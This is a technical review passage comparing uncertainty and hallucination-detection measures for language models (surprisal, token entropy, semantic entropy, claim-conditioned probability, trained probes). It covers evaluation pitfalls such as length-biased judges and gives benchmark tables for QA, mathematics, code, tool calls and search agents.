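Coverage is the share of answers that a system gives instead of withholding. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, six of them correctly. When its answers are sorted from lowest to highest uncertainty, the wrong ones are in positions 3, 7, 9 and 10 under score A, and in positions 2, 8, 9 and 10 under score B. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withholds more of them, starting with the most uncertain.

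| Answers kept | Score A | Score B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 71% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 77.8% | 74.2% | 88.7% |

The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) summarises such a table in one number. It divides the score's improvement over random withholding by the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring:

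PRR = (average for the score − average for random) / (average for perfect − average for random)

Withholding answers at random leaves the accuracy at 60% on average. Score A therefore has a PRR of 17.8 / 28.7, or 0.62, and score B has 0.50. A score that does worse than random has a negative PRR.

Both scores have the same AUROC, 19/24 or 0.79. A has the better PRR only because B ranks a wrong answer near the top of the list. That matters if the system keeps just two answers, but a system that keeps seven would do better with B. If the coverage is known in advance, the accuracy at that coverage is more useful than AUROC or PRR.

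Another reason Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC is that PRR works directly with graded quality. AUROC needs every output to be labeled right or wrong, so researchers have to choose a quality threshold for translations and summaries, and the threshold varies between papers.

### When the judge and the score share a bias

A test on thousands of answers usually relies on software to mark them, and the software makes mistakes. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the effect depends on whether those mistakes are related to the score. If they aren't, no score gains an unfair advantage. Every AUROC just moves closer to 0.5. For example, if 10% of the answers marked right are wrong and 10% of those marked wrong are right, an AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. (The paper calls this estimate unbiased, which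 is true of the order of the scores but not of the values.)

If the judge's mistakes are related to the score, the score's AUROC can come out too high or too low. More data doesn't correct this, because the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

Answer length often affects both the uncertainty score and whether an answer is marked correct. Many tests, including the original tests of semantic entropy by Kuhn and colleagues, have marked answers with ROUGE-L F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital city of France is Paris" scores 0.25 and fails the common threshold of 0.5. Sequence surprisal also tends to be higher for longer answers, so it gets credit for detecting errors when it flags correct answers that were marked wrong only because they are full sentences.

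Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long answers, with 25 right in each group. The judge makes no errors on the short answers but marks ten of the 25 right long answers wrong. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so using it as the uncertainty score should give an AUROC of 0.5. The measured AUROC is 0.60, and it would still be about 0.60 with a million answers.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores against seven ways of marking answers, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores depended on the marking method. Length alone was competitive when marking was based on word overlap or similarity between text vectors, but it came last when language models marked the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, each labelled by four people. The researchers recommend such judges but advise checking them against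 human labels on each new task. If the same model both judges the answers and helps to compute the score, errors in the marking and the score may again be related.

The simplest way to check whether the software's marking depends on length is to use the number of tokens as a score. If this score's AUROC is much lower when people mark the answers instead, the software's marking probably does depend on length. Another check is to compare the lengths of right answers that the software accepted and rejected in the human-labelled sample. Recalculating each score's AUROC among answers of similar length shows how much of its success depends on length.

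Length can also be a real sign of errors. In RAGTruth, where people marked the responses, 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's responses contained an unsupported claim, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. A longer response has more chances to go wrong. If each sentence had an independent 10% risk of an unsupported claim, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of eighteen-sentence responses would contain one. Within each fifth, the AUROC of length averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 across the models. Sequence surprisal kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B's responses but fell to chance or below for both Llama models.

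### Short outputs and long ones

The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues covers question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarization. The main tests used two base models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. The table shows the PRR for outputs of different lengths. Average disagreement is a graded alternative to semantic entropy. It averages, over pairs of sampled answers, how far the two answers are from entailing each other.

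| Characters in the output | Mean token entropy | Sequence surprisal | Semantic entropy | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

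For outputs of one to six characters, sampling several answers worked no better than plain surprisal. At 25 characters or more, both sampling methods worked better, and their advantage grew with length. Some of this pattern is probably due to the task rather than the length, because the shortest outputs come mainly from multiple-choice questions and the longest include arithmetic solutions.

For single claims within a longer text, the best measure was claim-conditioned probability. At each token, a small entailment model checks whether the most probable alternatives would preserve or contradict the meaning. The measure divides the total probability of the tokens that preserve it by the total probability of those that preserve or contradict it. In the Bank of Canada example, *cut* and *hold* contradict *raise*, so the result is 0.6. If the alternatives were *increase* and *lift*, the result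 would be 1, although the token entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases. On 2,499 claims from English biographies, this measure had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for surprisal and 0.64 for the highest token entropy in the claim. On Chinese biographies, its AUROC was only 0.61.

Claim-conditioned probability was poorly calibrated on long answers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, ten per prompt. The measure multiplies its token values, so a long answer scores near zero whether it is right or wrong. At 0.98 per token, for example, a 200-token answer scores 0.018. Such a score is useless as a probability of being correct, though it may still rank answers of similar length.

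Answer frequency, the share of samples that give the same final answer, was the best calibrated of the four measures in that study. When models stated their confidence in words, they mostly used a few high values that had little to do with accuracy. The probability that a model gives to "true" when judging its own answer was also a poor guide to accuracy. The study didn't test path entropy or semantic entropy because calibration requires values between 0 and 1, which all four of its measures produce.

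Müller and colleagues also found that instruction tuning concentrates nearly all the probability of a multiple-choice answer on one letter, so the entropy at that letter is close to zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, showed less of this effect. The good results for one- and two-character outputs in the LM-Polygraph tests came from base models, so they may not carry over to chat models.

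### Tasks where entropy is close to chance

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures on four tasks that involve hallucination. In one, RAGTruth, a response counts as wrong if it contains any claim that the source doesn't support. The other three ask for short facts, long factual texts, and information about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. The table gives the average AUROC over three models.

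| Measure | Unsupported by source | Short facts | Long factual texts | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence surprisal | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Averaged over the four tasks, token count scored 0.62, higher than mean token entropy and semantic entropy, which each scored about 0.55. On the questions about nonexistent things, token count probably did better because a refusal is shorter than an invented description. Semantic entropy probably works poorly on long responses because two long responses rarely entail each other in full. Nearly every sample then forms its own group, and the score is about the same for every prompt.

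Even the better results on short facts would be of little practical use with these models. They answered only 7% to 14% of the questions correctly, so even if a score ranked the answers perfectly, less than 28% of the top-ranked half would be correct. The models are Llama 2 and an early Mistral, which Agnimo and colleagues chose because RAGTruth has human labels for these models' responses. Current models are far more accurate, and the results might differ for them.

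### Reasoning, code and tool calls

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. A language model graded the responses. The table averages the AUROC over the four main models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The sampled version of surprisal averages surprisal per token over five samples. The probe is SAPLMA, which learns from labelled answers to the same kind of question.

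| Task | Surprisal per token | Sampled surprisal | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Answers from documents | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Theorem-based questions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
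| Tool calls | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 (two models) | 0.89 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe did best on seven of the eight tasks, but it was trained on 60% of each dataset. Among the other measures, surprisal from one answer did best on tool calls, perhaps because their fixed format leaves little room for harmless variation in wording.

Semantic entropy's weak result on mathematics seems to come from how it groups the samples, not from the samples themselves. Word overlap between the same samples gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. An entailment model may be unable to tell whether two worked solutions agree, whereas comparing only their final answers is easy.

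These figures may make the weaker measures look better than they are. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, though many are just above it. If the direction of every score had been fixed in advance, some should have fallen below 0.50. The software probably reversed any score whose AUROC would have been below 0.50, which a user without labels couldn't do. On RAGTruth, semantic entropy averaged 0.58 here, while Agnimo and colleagues found 0.42 with other models, which becomes exactly 0.58 when the score is reversed. For the Qwen3 models, single-answer and sampled surprisal also match to two decimal places in five of 16 cases, so at least some of those values are probably wrong.

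### Agents that search for answers

In the agent tests in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model took up to six steps to answer a question, reasoning and calling a search tool along the way. Every measure scored the same final answers to 1,024 questions in each setting. The sampling methods needed ten more complete runs per question.

| Measure | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
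|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.660 |
| Surprisal per token | 0.704 | 0.791 | 0.653 |
| Sequence surprisal | 0.689 | 0.796 | 0.666 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.830 | 0.692 |
| Trained reader of hidden states | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.719 |

Semantic entropy beat mean token entropy by 0.03 to 0.04. If the system withheld the riskiest 30% of its answers, this difference raised the accuracy of the rest by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

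The trained reader, which learned from 512 labelled questions, did best in all three settings. But on StrategyQA, withholding 30% of answers using its scores gave an accuracy only 0.2 points higher than using semantic entropy, a difference of one or two questions out of 717. Shi and colleagues didn't include the number of steps as a baseline. An agent that runs out of steps is probably wrong more often, so some of the measures may partly be detecting long runs.

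### How far a ranking carries over

Agnimo and colleagues measured whether the ranking of the measures stays the same when the task changes. With the model fixed, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two different tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so any two measures kept their order in about 55% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings were more stable when the model changed and the task stayed the same, with correlations from 0.30 for the nonexistent things to 0.71 for the long factual texts. A benchmark on the right task with a different model is therefore a better guide than one on the right model with a different task.

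The lowest rankings were more consistent. Measures of how far a response's hidden states lie from those of a training set were among the worst five in most combinations of task and model. They also did poorly in the LM-Polygraph tests, so there is little reason to start with them.

Neither entropy nor surprisal is consistently better. When both were averaged per token, surprisal was ahead in every length band of the LM-Polygraph benchmark. The two were almost equal on three of Agnimo and colleagues' tasks, and entropy was ahead on RAGTruth. Entropy was also slightly ahead in all three agent settings, and in the average result of the comparison that introduced TRACE.

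None of these five benchmarks reports summed path entropy, and neither does the TRACE comparison. Anyone running a new test can add it with almost no extra work.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Generations needed | Access needed | What it measures | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1 | Text | Length | No use where length and errors are unrelated |
| Sequence surprisal | 1 | Probability of each chosen token | How improbable the exact text is | Penalises long answers and unusual wording |
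| Summed path entropy | 1 | Token distributions | A rough estimate of uncertainty about the prompt | Grows with length, and gives no theoretical basis for ranking candidates |
| Mean path entropy | 1 | Token distributions | How undecided a typical step is | Dilutes spikes and counts connecting words |
| Worst window | 1 | Token distributions | The least certain stretch | Can flag a harmless choice of words |
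| Self-certainty | 1 per candidate | Token distributions | Distance from a uniform distribution | Usually does worse than a majority vote |
| Path entropy in a diffusion model | 1 | Distributions at all masked positions | How soon the rest of the text becomes predictable | Favours short answers followed by padding |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 1, plus an entailment model | Most probable tokens at each step | How likely the alternatives are to change the meaning | Shrinks with length and depends on the entailment model |
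| Answer frequency | About 10 | Text | Agreement on the final answer | Needs answers that software can compare |
| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus grouping | Text, with probabilities optional | Spread over different meanings | Weak on long texts, and can't rank candidates |
| Trained probe | 1 | Hidden states and labelled answers | Learned signs of an error | Needs retraining for each model |
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a question to the model | Text | What the model reports | Mostly takes a few high values |

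Apart from token counts and trained probes, all of these measures have trouble with confident errors.

### Which measure to try first

For short factual answers, sequence surprisal and the entropy of the first meaningful token are good starting points, and both need only one generation. The next step is to compare them on a few hundred labelled questions with semantic entropy, computed from five to ten samples per question. The extra sampling is worth using only if semantic entropy does clearly better. If the service returns only text, agreement between samples is the main option.

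For mathematical reasoning, the first choice is to sample several solutions, take a majority vote on the final answers, and use the winning answer's share of the votes as the confidence score. When it isn't feasible to sample several solutions for every question, surprisal or path entropy from a single solution can help identify hard questions that deserve more samples.

One score is rarely enough for a long text, so it makes sense to split the text into claims. If the text is supposed to follow a source, each claim should be checked against that source, because uncertainty measures were poor at detecting unsupported claims. Without a source, claim-conditioned probability can help decide which claims a person or search tool should check first.

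For agents, the surprisal per token of a tool call takes little compute and can serve as a warning before the call runs. For the final answer after several steps, mean token entropy and the number of steps are reasonable baselines. Semantic entropy may do slightly better, but it requires repeating the whole run, which is safe only if the agent's actions have no lasting effects. A trained probe is worth trying if the hidden states and several hundred labelled runs are available. Any threshold needs retesting when the model or the agent harness changes.
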